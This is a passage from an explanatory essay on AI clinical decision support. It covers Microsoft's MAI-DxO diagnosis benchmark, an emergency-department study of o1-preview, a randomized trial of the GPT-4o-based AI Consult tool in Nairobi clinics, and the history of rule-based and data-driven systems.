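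Microsoft researchers built a test around that problem, which Gorry had studied in the 1960s. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* turns 304 of the hospital's cases into consultations in which a doctor or program starts with a short summary and must ask for everything else. A separate model holds the full case and releases findings only on request, and every visit and test has a price. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses and choose tests. In an early version of the study, it reached 80 percent accuracy, while generalist doctors averaged 20 percent, and it spent a fifth less on tests than they did.

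Reports from the fall of 2026 give a smaller but still large lead. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) describes the system as more than twice as accurate as general physicians, and *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (Fox News, 2026) puts its accuracy at 83 percent. But a generalist would usually refer one of these patients to a specialist, so the comparison doesn't show what the patient would lose by seeing human doctors.

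A doctor who uses a model also affects its answers. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers ran models on the hospital's cases alone, then with an expert's comments, and then with misleading ones. The models followed both good and bad guidance. This is a serious weakness, because the value of a second opinion depends on its independence from the first. *AI Consilium* (2026) adds that a second opinion involves more than a list of diagnoses, but most of these tests have scored only that list.

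### From published cases to the clinic

The study of o1-preview, published in *Science* in April 2026, also used real emergency patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) explains that researchers in Boston graded the model's diagnoses at three points between arrival and admission. The model was right or close in 67 percent of cases and physicians in 55 percent, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). These patients had not been picked to teach a lesson, so the result is better evidence about ordinary work than the published cases. But doctors had already treated them, so the study could not show whether the model's advice would have helped.

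Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) addressed that question in a trial in Kenya, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They studied AI Consult, a tool built into the electronic records of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often work without a doctor, typed their usual notes. Like HELP, the tool ran automatically. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to check the notes and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with advice if it found a problem. It cost about four cents a patient.

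The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it, and followed 9,691 patients for two weeks in 2025. Independent family doctors then reviewed the results.

| | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failed within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Hospitalized or died | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Median length of visit | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

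Neither difference in the patients' health was statistically significant. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23 percent, but the data were compatible with anything from a 45 percent reduction to an 8 percent increase. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. But in a review of 2,000 visits, officers with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan.

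The reviewers also examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 92 percent of the advice as safe and appropriate and 4 percent as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in only 20 percent of cases and partly in 57 percent, and the reviewers thought their response justified in just 28 percent. Some of the possible benefit was therefore lost after the model produced its advice, as happened with McDonald's reminders in the 1970s.

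One officer, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed, in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A single case can't outweigh the trial's main result, but a trial that measures outcomes at two weeks could miss the benefit of finding such a defect early. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) calls the study one of the first randomized trials of its kind. OpenAI gave the clinics computing credits and technical help but had no part in the study's design or analysis. The trial used a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, and Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to do better.

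### Did data replace rules?

Histories of the field often place experts' rules first and learning from data later. *Harnessing the power of clinical decision support systems* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) traces the field from rule-based expert systems in the 1970s to today's AI-driven tools. Its timeline goes straight from Ledley and Lusted's article to MYCIN and INTERNIST-1, omitting the programs in between.

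Those programs, by Brodman, Davis, Warner and the Leeds group, took much of their knowledge from patients' records. Avanzo and colleagues count Gwilym Lodwick's 1963 work on bone tumors, which used Bayes' theorem, as the first machine learning on medical images. The expert systems were partly a reaction against such methods. Kulikowski describes a field that alternated between expert knowledge and data and has gradually begun to combine them, which fits the evidence better.

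Rules are also still used where they work well. Chen and colleagues list warnings about drug interactions and allergies among the benefits of current systems, and a written rule is a sensible way to produce them. Doctors already know that a patient with a penicillin allergy should not get penicillin. A program would have difficulty learning this from patient records, because doctors avoid giving the drug to such patients, so the records contain few examples of what happens when they do.

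Written rules do less well with the untidy notes of an ordinary visit. Agweyu and colleagues write that rule-based tools helped staff in poorer countries' clinics follow protocols, but that rigid logic and heavy data entry limited the tools' effect. AI Consult's designers therefore combined written rules with a model trained on data. GPT-4o read the notes under written instructions to follow Kenya's national treatment guidelines. The instructions also defined how serious a problem had to be for a yellow or red signal, and gave examples.

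These instructions work differently from the rules in HELP or MYCIN. HELP applied the limit of 18 in its acidosis rule every time. A language model usually follows a written limit, but its design doesn't guarantee that it will. The clinics can change a guideline by editing a sentence, as MYCIN's specialists could change a rule, but they then have to check the model's advice on real notes to see whether the change worked.
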